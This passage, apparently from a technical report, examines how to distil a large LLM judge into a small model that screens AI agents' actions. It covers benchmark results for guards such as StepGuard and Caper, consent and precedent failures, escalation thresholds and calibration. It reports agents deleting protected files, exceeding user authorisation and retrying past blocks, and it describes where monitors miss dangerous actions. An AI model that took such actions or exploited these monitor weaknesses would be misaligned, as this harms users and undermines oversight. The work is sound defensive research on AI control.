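StepGuard's headline result is a 77.3% reduction in successful attacks, while completion of harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 points. These figures are averages across AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The guard cut successful attacks by 95% on AgentDojo without reducing task completion, but by only 56% on AgentDyn, where completion fell by 6.6 points. The averages leave out AgentHarm, where the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that no guard they tested balanced safety and task completion well on that benchmark.

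The results for ShieldAgent-THU show why testing a guard on recorded steps can't replace testing it in a running agent. Its scores imply that it flagged about 95% of the unsafe recorded steps from AgentDojo, but attacks on the running agent succeeded 18.1% of the time with the guard, compared with 25.1% without one. Part of the gap may arise because other agents produced the recorded steps. A running agent can also try again after a block, so an attack may get several chances to pass the guard.

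On AgentDojo, StepGuard wrote 196 tokens and took 0.6 seconds per check, which came to about 7% of the total task time.

### Running the student silently beside the judge

Before a student controls anything, a developer can run it silently in ordinary sessions. The agent's software sends each action to both models and logs both verdicts, but only the judge's verdict takes effect, so the student's mistakes harm nobody. The test includes actions in the proportions that occur in real use. If the student runs on users' own machines, the developer can also see from the log how often it would have exceeded the latency budget.

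Le and colleagues used a similar idea to test LinkedIn's search. They replayed past queries through new search models and had the student grade the results before any user saw them. They found that one model returned 16% fewer good results for queries about companies. In live monitoring, the student's grades also showed a 40% rise in poor results during an incident in which LinkedIn's closest measure of user behaviour barely changed.

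#### How long to run it

The test must run until the judge has blocked enough actions to measure how often the student blocks them too. If the judge blocks 50 actions and the student blocks 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the student's true rate runs from 67% to 89%. Measuring a rate near 90% to within about 5 points takes about 140 blocks. OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions, and at that rate the developer would need about 14,400 reviewed actions to get 140 blocks.

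#### Comparing by type of action

An overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 40 of the judge's 50 blocks are uploads of private data and 10 are deletions on a shared server. A student that blocks all of the same uploads but only half of the deletions still reproduces 90% of the judge's blocks. The developer should therefore calculate separate rates for actions that delete data, send it out, change permissions or install software. Ordinary logs will contain only a few blocks of some types, so the developer can add constructed cases, such as the branch examples, and report those results separately to avoid distorting the rates for ordinary use.

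#### Finding the ceiling

The judge may give different verdicts on the same action, which limits how well the student can score. To measure this, the developer should run the judge a second time on every action it blocked and on a random sample of those it allowed. If the second run repeats 45 of the 50 blocks, a student that reproduces 40 can be expected to gain only about 5 more blocks, rather than 10.

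Rerunning the judge only on cases where the two models disagree would make the student look better than it is. Some of the judge's verdicts would change by chance, and because only two verdicts are possible, every change would produce a match with the student.

To guard against another bias, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) fixed its rule for choosing a judge before running each candidate twice on a sample that people had labelled. Before looking at the student's results, a developer should likewise write down the maximum miss rate and false block rate it is allowed.

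#### Checking who was right

People then need to label a sample of the logged actions without knowing which model gave which verdict. Disagreements between the models are the most efficient to check, because one of the two must be wrong. But reviewers also need to check actions that both models allowed, because these include any dangerous ones that both missed. In the worked example, the judge and the cautious student both allowed 9,890 of the 10,000 actions. A random sample of these would contain few dangerous ones, so it makes sense to sample more of the riskier types and correct for the oversampling when calculating the overall rate.

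#### Letting the student decide

The developer needs a final test in a sandbox to see what the agent does after the student blocks an action, because during silent running the session follows the judge's decisions. In the sandbox, the agent attempts the same tasks with no screen, with the judge screening its actions and with the student screening them. Each condition needs several runs because the agent may act differently each time. The developer can then compare the harm done, the tasks completed and the time taken.

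It helps to track individual tasks as well as totals, because a screen can rescue some tasks and ruin others. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-based checks that stopped faulty tool calls and told the agent what to correct. It reports separately that the checks recovered 19.9% of failures and had a false positive rate of 0.5%. The checks targeted mistakes such as missing arguments, not dangerous actions, but a student's helpful and harmful effects can be reported separately in the same way. If the agent completes as many tasks with the student as with the judge, the developer should still look at which tasks were lost with the student, since they may all involve the same kind of authorised command.

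## Where the small model departs from the judge: nuanced cases

A case is *nuanced* if the command alone doesn't determine the verdict. The deciding fact may be what the user authorised, what a script contains or what someone wrote forty steps earlier. A small model can score well overall without learning to use such facts, because most commands are plainly harmless and some others are plainly dangerous.

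Matched pairs reveal whether it has learned. Both cases in a pair have the same command, but one fact differs, so the right verdict is "allow" in one case and "block" in the other. The student gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A screen that ignores the changed fact and blocks the command with probability $b$ each time gets the pair right with probability

$$b(1-b) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so it can't expect to score more than 25%. By that standard, the notes that the phone screen built by Zhang and colleagues keeps on authorisation made a real difference. The screen judged 63% of its 35 pairs correctly with them and 20% without. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 46% to 77%.

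The table gives an invented or adapted pair for each kind of nuanced case.

| What decides | Action | Allow | Block | Shortcut a student might learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of consent | Refund $80 to a customer | The manager's permission to issue refunds is in force | The manager has withdrawn it | Any permission on record counts |
| Setting | `make clean && make` | "Clean" deletes only old build files | "Clean" also deletes the source code | Familiar commands are safe |
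| Fact missing from the record | Upload `report.pdf` to a shared folder | Only the team can open the folder | Anyone can open it | Give the usual verdict for uploads |
| Fact far back in the record | `dropdb staging` (deletes a database) | Forty steps ago, the user called the database disposable | Forty steps ago, the user mentioned that a colleague needed it | Only the last few steps matter |
| Unfamiliar tool | `archive_account 42` | The tool hides the account, and a user can restore it | The tool permanently deletes the account | Judge a tool by its name |
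| Earlier approval | Delete `crm_2022.csv`, just after deleting a similar file that was no longer on legal hold | The legal department has lifted the hold on this file too | This file is still on hold | Repeat the verdict on the similar file |

### How far the user's consent reaches

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own judge were errors about consent, so a small model trained to copy a judge can inherit this weakness and add to it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested consent separately from the action in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed action and four sets of evidence about permission. The action is authorised under two sets and forbidden under the other two. The evidence varies in who gave the permission, what it covers and whether it still applies. Three annotators with security experience labelled all 200 cases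 and initially agreed on 186.

Two of the eight guards judged all 160 test cases correctly. One was Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering, and the other was GPT-OSS Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model that applies a written policy. Qwen3Guard, a text moderation model, allowed every authorised action but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

Jing and colleagues also compared two sizes of the same model family under identical settings, with reasoning mode switched off. The table shows the range over three runs.

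| Model and output | Authorised actions allowed, out of 80 | Forbidden actions allowed, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, verdict only | 41–71 | 0–14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, verdict only | 73–74 | 0–2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, verdict with structured reasons | 68–69 | 0–6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, verdict with structured reasons | 74–75 | 0 |

When the models gave only a verdict, the larger one allowed about 17 more authorised actions on average. When they also had to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence, the difference shrank to about 6. Part of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from the answer format. However, the structured output takes about 320 tokens per decision instead of 6, which is too slow for a tight latency limit.

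The structured results also depended on software that forced the output into a fixed format. Without it, the 9-billion-parameter model gave no usable decision in about three-quarters of cases. The system blocked the action in all of those cases, which made the model look cautious because it allowed only one or two forbidden actions per run.

Changing the blocking threshold doesn't help a screen tell which actions the user authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines guards that score how strongly a piece of content influenced a tool call. It reports that at thresholds which flagged no harmless calls, these guards missed 62.5% of unauthorised actions with one model and 75% with another. Lower thresholds caught more but also flagged authorised calls. A small model that has learned only to recognise suspicious-looking actions would face the same tradeoff.

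### Running the command first: Caper

The command `make clean && make` removes old build files and rebuilds a program. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what gets deleted. If the screen's input doesn't include that file, the harmless and dangerous cases look identical, and the screen will block them equally often. Its miss rate on the dangerous cases and its false block rate on the harmless ones must then add up to 100%. Even a more capable model can lower one rate only by raising the other by the same amount.

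*The Oversight Gap* (2026) demonstrates this limit with transcripts that lacked the information needed to classify them. Monitors were right on 49.6% to 50.3% of them, whether the transcripts had 2 turns or 64.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe Caper, a system that gets the missing information by running the command before deciding whether to accept its effects:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access.
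2. It runs the command there and traces what the command does, while withholding the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the trace into a report of file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full trace.
4. A language model, the approver, receives the user's task, the earlier steps, the command and the report, and gives a verdict.
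5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and releases the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

#### Results

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. Without a screen, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8% did, and it blocked the command in only 1.0% of the harmless versions. With six existing systems, between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. One of these systems, the guard that Mou and colleagues trained, blocked 8.8% of both the harmful and the harmless commands, as expected of a screen that can't tell them apart.

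When Claude Code's auto mode ran on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of a Claude model, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing its judge with Caper, which used the same model, reduced this to 6.9%.

The gain was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 tasks with more varied risks. Harm fell from 19.7% without a screen to 6.7% with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the best existing system. But the agent safely completed fewer tasks, 48.6% instead of 57.4%, because it more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

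#### Missing information or weak reasoning

Wu and colleagues then varied the approver's information and capability separately on the 102 dangerous tasks and their twins.

| Approver | Information | Dangerous tasks harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Stronger model | The same, with effects predicted from the files | 3.9% | 61.8% |
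| Stronger model | The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Weaker model | Conversation and command | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model | The same, with observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Nearly all the false blocks came from missing information, since the report removed most of them for both models. Much of the remaining harm came from weak reasoning, since with the same kind of report, 34 tasks ended in harm under the weaker approver and 8 under the stronger one. The weaker model's harm rate rose from 25.5% to 33.3% with the report, but that is a difference of only eight tasks, and each task ran once, so it could be chance. Caper's reports would therefore probably reduce a small student's false blocks, but not necessarily its misses.

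Predicting a command's effects worked much less well than observing them. The stronger model could read the relevant files and work out what the command would probably do, but it remained uncertain and still blocked most of the harmless counterparts.

#### Added delay and limits

The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, so reading the report added no measurable delay. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. This delay matters more for a fast student than for a large judge, and alone would exceed the 0.375-second budget in the earlier example. It would make sense to reserve the sandbox for commands that run scripts or build files whose contents the student hasn't seen.

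Caper can't test an action that takes effect on another machine. If the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the command fails because there is no network. The report can show only the attempted connection, not who owns the branches or whether the user meant the remote ones. For the upload in the table, ordinary software can supply the missing fact, as Anthropic's software already does for its judge.

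### Decisive facts far back in the record

A student with a short input may never receive the message about the staging database, and a longer input does not ensure that the student will use it. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested this problem in agents rather than screens. GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of long tasks safely when it was given the safety constraint explicitly, but 12.4 percentage points fewer when it had to retrieve the constraint from a long history. Defences that also had to find the constraint in the raw history helped little or made matters worse, while those given the correct rule directly worked much better.

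Giving a judge more history can make it slightly worse. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model judge that saw only the current step had an early-intervention rate of 52% over all tasks. The rate rose to 59% when the judge also saw the five preceding steps, but was 55% when it saw the entire history. These differences are small. The judge's rate also fell from 71% on tasks of 3 to 8 steps to 47% on tasks of 15 to 20 steps, and even the longest tasks were short by the standards of coding agents. Models differ in how well they handle length. Of seven monitors in *The Oversight Gap* that were nearly perfect on short sessions, two were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores didn't predict which.

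The alternative is to keep the important facts in a fixed place. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a phone agent finds the right recipient's number at step 2 but selects someone else at step 6. The student receives only the last three steps, so it needs its notes to notice the mismatch. Removing the notes on authorisation reduced the share of violations the student recognised and blocked from 82.8% to 73.1%, and raised the share of harmless tasks in which it blocked an action from 20.5% to 31.9%. Without those facts, the student made more errors of both kinds, as it would if it were guessing.

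The notes also list completed operations, because permission to send one payment doesn't cover a second. Without that list, the student judged 18 of the 35 pairs correctly instead of 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

For a coding agent, the software could keep every standing permission and prohibition at the top of the student's input, in the user's own words. If the student summarized them instead, it could turn a limited permission into a general one.

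### Unfamiliar tools and rules

A student can learn the right verdicts for familiar rules without learning to read a rule. When Li and colleagues deleted the rule that had been broken from the policy, the specialised guard DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict less often than a smaller general model, which suggests it had this problem. When they shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while that of the general 4-billion-parameter model with written reasoning stayed at about 77%.

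Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened the guard's ability to reason about policies. This is one possible explanation, since the models also differ in other ways and the tests used text rather than agent actions. To address the problem, Li and colleagues gave each training example a different list of rules, which stops a student from relying on a rule's position or memorising the list. A student that copies one judge's fixed policy doesn't need this variety until the policy changes.

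A model that does well on rules in ordinary language can still make mistakes on formal ones. Jing and colleagues also tested 1,215 requests under formal access rules from public software projects. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which had made no mistakes on their written scenarios, wrongly denied 174 of 767 authorised requests. In one, a user was allowed to view an expense because they had submitted it, but this permission had to be worked out from a chain of rules. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning, made 11 errors across the 1,215 requests.

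New tools can be easier for the student to handle than new rules if the tools resemble old ones. Zhang and colleagues' final student recognised violations about as well in new apps as in familiar ones, although reinforcement learning had improved its score by 9.3 points in familiar apps and only 3.0 in new ones. The student needs a description of what a new tool such as `archive_account` does. Training could include pairs of examples in which the tool's name stays the same but its description changes, so that the student can't rely on the name.

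### Earlier approvals taken as precedent

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* shows that a correct decision can lead to a wrong one later. In the experiment, a small model acts as a guard and receives ten requests in a row. In one set of tasks, the requests are to delete files. The seventh file is under an active legal hold, so the guard must not delete it. The third is either an ordinary file or a look-alike whose similar hold the legal department has lifted. Everything else stays the same. Two other sets of tasks involve refunds and software packages.

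All 13 models broke the rule more often after the look-alike than after an ordinary item. The table shows some of these models, each at the sampling settings that produced its largest effect. An episode is safe if the guard doesn't act on the restricted item.

| Model | Parameters | Safe after an ordinary item | Safe after a look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 30B (3B active) | 94.5% | 47.1% |
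| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 31.6B (3B active) | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5B | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27.8B | 100.0% | 98.9% |

The models seem to repeat their earlier decision on a similar item instead of checking the new item's status. When the researchers changed the guard's recorded decision on the similar item from "release" to "skip", the guard became more likely to skip the restricted item too. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect. In two Qwen models, the internal states still distinguished the restricted item from an ordinary one, so the information was present but didn't determine the verdict.

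An action screen may be less vulnerable, because the earlier actions in its record were taken by the agent, not the screen. Rewriting the guard's earlier decision as someone else's removed most of the effect in six of seven models, but this result didn't hold on a new set of tasks. Judging each action without the earlier verdicts also helped most models, but made them ask the user more often. Retries increase the risk. When the same request arrived ten times, each in a new session, Nemotron-3.5 released the restricted item at least once in 75% of cases with a look-alike and 18% without one.

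#### What paired distillation repaired

The researchers corrected the fault with *paired decision distillation*. The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, handled queues that each contained a restricted item and a look-alike, in either order. It also handled mirrored queues in which the restriction on the same item had been lifted. Eleven students then learned the teacher's decisions from 2,808 examples.

On new examples of the three kinds of task used in training, every student was safe in nearly 100% of episodes after a look-alike. The students also released the look-alikes at least as often as before, so they didn't achieve this by refusing everything.

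Without matched look-alike examples in the training data, two Qwen students were safe in 94% and 98% of episodes, but a third student, granite-4.2-8B, fell from 82% before training to 42%. The choice of teacher mattered even more. Three students that copied the actions of Nemotron-3.5, the most affected model, were safe in only 37% to 39% of episodes, down from 73% to 82% before training. A developer should therefore test the judge for this fault before copying it.

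#### What it did not repair

The repair didn't always carry over to two kinds of task absent from training, approving timesheets and dispatching maintenance work. It removed almost all of the effect in most students, but only 9% of it in Nemotron-Cascade-2. It also failed the test in Jais-3-7B, though that result is uninformative because the original effect on those tasks was only 0.4 percentage points. Even the successful transfers are limited evidence, because the same software generated all the tasks with the same structure. A developer can't assume that pairs about file deletion will teach a student to handle refunds.

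### Better data or a larger model

One view is that screening actions is a narrow job, so a small model can do it well with enough suitable examples. The student only has to answer a few recurring questions about whether an action is authorized and what it would do, not plan or write code. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) takes this view furthest by arguing for a separate guard that reads only the user's message and decides whether it confirms the specific action. That makes the task smaller and keeps hostile text out of the guard's input, but a guard that reads only the latest message would miss a restriction the user gave earlier.

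Paired distillation is the best evidence for this view, because a few thousand examples corrected a serious fault without making any model larger. The fault was also milder in a model with 2.5 billion parameters than in one with 30 billion, so size didn't reliably predict it. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support the view. Their trained student, with 2 billion parameters, blocked something in 15.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 17.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the same family with a detailed prompt but no special training. The student also made far fewer premature blocks, but it allowed 20.3% of violations, compared with 11.7% for the larger model. StepGuard, with 4 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.4 on average across its benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain few cases that depend on subtle consent.

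The opposing view is that judging intent draws on general knowledge and reasoning, which small models lack. This view fits OpenAI's remark that stronger models better understand what users want, the comparison of Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-27B, and the misses of Caper's weaker approver. However, none of these comparisons gave the smaller model matched training data, so they don't show how much training could improve it.

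*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its small model learned from a large judge. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared possible next commands for a coding agent and chose the most useful. A student with 9 billion parameters trained on 117,000 of these comparisons. On new tasks, its agreement with the judge's top choice among eight commands rose from 38.5% to 57.8%. Another model identified the student's remaining clear mistakes, and 67.4% of them concerned what a command would do or whether it could work in the current environment. Those mistakes look more like gaps in knowledge than confusion about the job. But Kang and colleagues didn't train a larger student on the same data, so they can't show that the student's size caused the mistakes.

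The evidence favours better data over a larger student for fixing repeated faults such as following a precedent, at least on tasks like those in training. Size probably matters more when the student has to infer the effect of an unusual command or apply a new rule. Neither better data nor a larger student will help if the deciding fact is missing. Training small and large students on the same matched pairs, then adding more pairs, would settle the dispute. The small students should gradually catch up if data is the limit, but level off at a lower score if size is.

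### An experiment that could decide

No published study appears to measure how a student model's agreement with its judge on the safety of agent actions changes with difficulty. The closest result is from Kang and colleagues, whose student model agreed with the judge on 68.1% of choices in the first four turns and 54.1% in turns 17 to 32. Their judge ranked usefulness, not safety, and later turns aren't necessarily harder. Tasks that last that long may also differ from those that end early.

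A direct experiment could work as follows. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Write 200 test pairs for each of the six kinds of nuanced case, based on real logs where possible. Vary the difficulty within each kind, for example by placing the deciding fact 2, 10 or 40 steps back. Use different tasks and tools for the training pairs.
2. Have three people label every case without seeing any model's verdict. Keep the cases on which they disagree as a separate group.
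3. Run the judge six times on each case, with the same input the student will receive. Use five runs to measure how consistent the judge is and the sixth to measure agreement.
4. Train students with about 1, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters from one model family. Give each the same ordinary examples plus 0, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 matched pairs, labelled by the judge. Repeat each combination with three random seeds, which makes 48 training runs.
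5. Train a second set of students on equally many extra examples that aren't matched, to check whether the pairs help more than additional data of any kind.
6. Test every student again with the deciding fact written beside the command, in a form that doesn't reveal the verdict.

With 200 pairs of each kind, a score near 60% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The developer should compare how often the student agrees with the judge to how often the judge agrees with itself on the same group of cases.

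| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small students approach the large ones as the number of pairs grows | They lacked suitable training data |
| Small students level off below the large ones | Model size is the limit |
| Students of every size score 25% or less until they receive the deciding fact | The input lacked information |
| Students agree with the judge but not with the people | They have copied the judge's errors |
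| Students do well only on tasks like those in training | They have learned particular patterns, not the general rule |

The explanation may differ between the six kinds, so averaging over all of them could hide it. For example, a small student might match a large one on precedents after training on 1,000 pairs but still do worse on unfamiliar rules after 16,000.

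## Passing doubtful actions upward, and retraining on the answers

A student that handles routine commands well and vague requests badly can still be useful if it can tell them apart, because it can decide the clear cases itself and leave the rest to the large judge or a person. Usually, the student estimates the probability that an action is dangerous, and the agent's software compares that estimate with two thresholds. The software runs the action if the estimate is below the lower threshold, blocks it if the estimate is above the upper one, and escalates anything in between.

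*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a tool-call guard with the same three outcomes but no adjustable thresholds. A model answers "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain", and only uncertain calls go to a further check of whether the user's intent or planted text caused the call. But developers can't easily predict when a model will answer "uncertain". *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested models that could act on their own prediction or escalate it. Qwen3.5-9B usually acted once its accuracy passed about 54%, while Mistral Small 24B escalated until its accuracy reached 85%. With a numerical estimate, the developer can choose the threshold for escalating.

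### Setting the thresholds from costs

Let $p$ be the risk that an action is dangerous, $C_M$ the cost of a miss, $C_F$ the cost of a false block and $C_E$ the cost of escalating, including the delay. Allowing the action costs $pC_M$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)C_F$. If the judge never erred, escalating would cost only $C_E$ and would be the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{C_E}{C_M} < p < 1-\frac{C_E}{C_F}$$

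If both errors have a loss of 1, this becomes the rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies that rule to agents.

Suppose escalation takes 3 seconds of the user's time, a false block takes a minute, and repairing a miss takes 3,000 seconds (50 minutes). The thresholds are then 0.1% and 95%. Without a judge to escalate to, the screen would need a single threshold of $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$, or about 2%.

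Real judges make mistakes. If the judge misses a share $m$ of the dangerous actions it receives and blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the thresholds become

$$t_{\text{low}}=\frac{C_E+fC_F}{(1-m)C_M+fC_F},\qquad t_{\text{high}}=\frac{(1-f)C_F-C_E}{(1-f)C_F+mC_M}$$

With the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false block rate of Anthropic's judge, the lower threshold rises slightly to 0.13%, but the upper one falls from 95% to about 10%. For an action with a 50% risk, the expected loss is 30 seconds from blocking and about 258 seconds from escalating, nearly all of it from the chance that the judge releases a dangerous action. When misses cause large losses and the judge is fallible, the student should block many actions itself. The judge's error rates will probably be higher on escalated actions, because doubtful cases are harder.

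The consequences of a wrong decision also depend on the action. Deleting a file that has a backup may take a minute to undo, while deleting a shared database may take days. For the most damaging actions, the lower threshold can be so close to zero that no student's estimate is precise enough to use, so a fixed rule that always escalates them is safer.

A developer who can't put numbers on these costs can start from how many escalations the judge can handle. *LEASH* (2026), which hands difficult tasks from a weak agent to a strong one, sets its thresholds so that a chosen share of past tasks would have been escalated. An action screen can do the same with logged actions. If the judge can handle 8.5% of all actions and a fixed rule already escalates 2%, the thresholds should escalate $(0.085-0.02)/(1-0.02)$, or 6.6%, of the rest.

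### The average wait and the longest wait

Suppose the student takes 0.05 seconds, the judge takes 3 seconds, and the student escalates 8.5% of actions, the share of ordinary calls that the first stage of Anthropic's judge wrongly flagged. The average delay is

$$0.05 + 0.085 \times 3 = 0.305 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 0.31 seconds. Over 200 actions, the agent waits about a minute in total, compared with ten minutes if the judge reviewed everything. But the 17 escalated actions each wait 3.05 seconds. The average meets the 0.375-second budget from the earlier example, and every escalation exceeds it eightfold. A developer therefore needs one limit for the student and another for escalated actions.

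Adding a medium-sized model between the small model and the large judge can shorten the average delay. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) proposes this arrangement for checking prompts. A model with 0.8 billion parameters flags borderline cases, a 4-billion-parameter model decides them, and people review any that remain uncertain. If a middle model took 0.5 seconds and settled 70% of the escalated actions, the average delay would fall to 0.17 seconds, although actions that still needed the large judge would take slightly longer.

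### Misses that escalation can't recover

The judge never receives an action that the student confidently allows. If the student allows a share $a$ of dangerous actions and escalates a share $e$, the combined miss rate is

$$a + em$$

so even a perfect judge can't bring it below $a$. The table follows 1,000 dangerous actions, of which the student confidently allows 100. The judge misses 17% of those it receives.

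| What happens to the other 900 | Allowed by the student | Released by the judge | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student blocks 600 and escalates 300 | 100 | 51 | 151 |
| Student escalates all 900 | 100 | 153 | 253 |
| Student escalates all 900 to a perfect judge | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Sending every flagged action to the judge reduces false blocks but gives the judge more chances to allow a dangerous action, as happened in the second stage of auto mode.

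Escalation helps only when the judge is right and the student is wrong. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with two text moderation models. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 67.0 with 1 billion parameters and 70.5 with 8 billion. An ideal router would use the larger model only for cases where it corrects the smaller one. This router scored 81.0 and sent 5.1% of cases to the larger model. It needs to know the correct answers in advance, so its score is an upper limit.

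Lee and colleagues then trained a small network to find these cases from the smaller model's internal state. It averaged an F1 of 49.6 at choosing which cases to escalate, compared with 34.7 for a rule that escalated whenever the smaller model's verdict probabilities were uncertain. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant to correct its confidence, lowered the rule's F1 to 16.6. With two verdicts, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of cases from most to least uncertain, so the drop must come from keeping the same cutoff after the probabilities changed. Developers therefore need to reset the cutoff after any such correction.

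### What a 10% risk should mean

Thresholds based on costs depend on accurate risk estimates from the student. A student is *calibrated* if, for example, about one in ten of the actions it gives a 10% risk are dangerous. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily calibrated. *SafeHarness* assigns a risk of 0.15 to every call its model labels "safe", which would be calibrated only if 15% of those calls were dangerous.

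The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies to guards. Adapted to risk estimates, it sorts $N$ actions into bins by stated risk and averages the gap in each:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\left|d_k-\bar p_k\right|$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of actions in bin $k$, $d_k$ is the share that are dangerous, and $\bar p_k$ is the average stated risk.

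A low average calibration error can hide the errors that matter most to an action screen. Suppose the student gives 9,000 of 10,000 actions a risk of 0.1%, but 0.3% of those 9,000 are dangerous. The student would allow 27 dangerous actions instead of the expected 9, yet this adds only 0.0018 to the calibration error. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore also counts the cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards in its tests, but made substantially more of these errors than the best-calibrated guard.

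Calibration isn't enough either, because a student that gave every action the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones.

### Does calibration survive distillation?

Training a student to match its judge's predictions transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibrated confidence, a point *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) makes about distillation in general. The judge's confidence may come from correctly interpreting a command that the student can only match to training examples. If the student copies that confidence without being able to interpret the command, it will be overconfident on similar ones.

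A student can also inherit its teacher's bad calibration. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answering mathematics questions averaged 74.5% confidence but only 44.7% accuracy. A student distilled from its output probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal states and distilled a new student from that classifier instead. This student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 points to 6.

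Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution. On tool-use tasks, one student's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.6%, while its stated confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.6%. The gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed (32.4 points before and 32.0 after), and it narrowed on science questions, although the paper describes distillation as making overconfidence worse. But the student lost the ability to signal doubt on tool use. It gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of comparisons, down from 39.6%.

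The proposed remedy has the student attempt each task several times during training and uses its success rate as the confidence target. This cut the tool-use gap to 0.7 points without reducing accuracy. For an action screen, the equivalent would be to compare several of the student's verdicts on each training action with human-checked labels.

None of these studies tested a screen distilled from a judge, and Lin and colleagues describe the transfer of calibration to smaller agents as largely untested, so the developer has to measure the screen's calibration. Soft labels reflect only the judge's consistency. The developer should therefore use human labels to fit any correction for overconfidence, such as temperature scaling, and account for the real share of dangerous actions.

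Poor calibration can reduce the quality of results when a small model decides which cases to escalate. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested escalation from small to large models in educational scoring. With two Claude models, escalation cut cost by 76% and median delay by 61% compared with always using the large one, with no statistically significant loss of quality. With two Gemini models, quality fell because the small model's confidence did not reliably predict its mistakes.

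### Reading doubt from the agent's own words

Another possible signal is how surprising a small model finds the text that the agent has just written. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, use this to predict whether a coding agent's next command will fail:

1. They train Qwen3-4B on the agent's past trajectories so that it learns to predict the agent's text.
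2. Before a command runs, the small model reads the last three steps and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. It generates nothing, so this takes about 0.1 seconds on a data-centre GPU.
3. Software summarises the results separately for the agent's reasoning and its commands. Failing steps tend to have more uncertain reasoning but less uncertain commands, so combining the two would partly cancel the signal.
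4. A simple statistical model turns the summaries into a probability of success. If it is too low, the agent has to plan the step again.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the score ranked a working command above a failing one 77% of the time, compared with 61% before the small model's training. The results with the gate in place were mixed:

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code (data science) |
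|---|---|---|
| Commands that failed, without and with the gate | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Failing commands that the gate stopped | 72% | 69% |
| Working commands that the gate stopped | 14% | 16% |
| Tasks completed, without and with the gate | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |
| Change in tokens used | −14% | −19% |

Training the small model also made its probabilities more informative but slightly less calibrated. The Brier score, which measures the average squared error of the probabilities, improved from 0.127 to 0.101, while calibration error rose from 0.015 to 0.024. All these results come from single runs.

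The gate predicts whether code will fail, not whether it is dangerous. The command that deletes three shared branches runs without error, so a perfect gate would let it through but stop a harmless command with a typo. The score might still help a screen decide what to escalate, since a confused agent may be more likely to misread a request, but Grotov and Malykh didn't test this.

### Execute, ask or refuse

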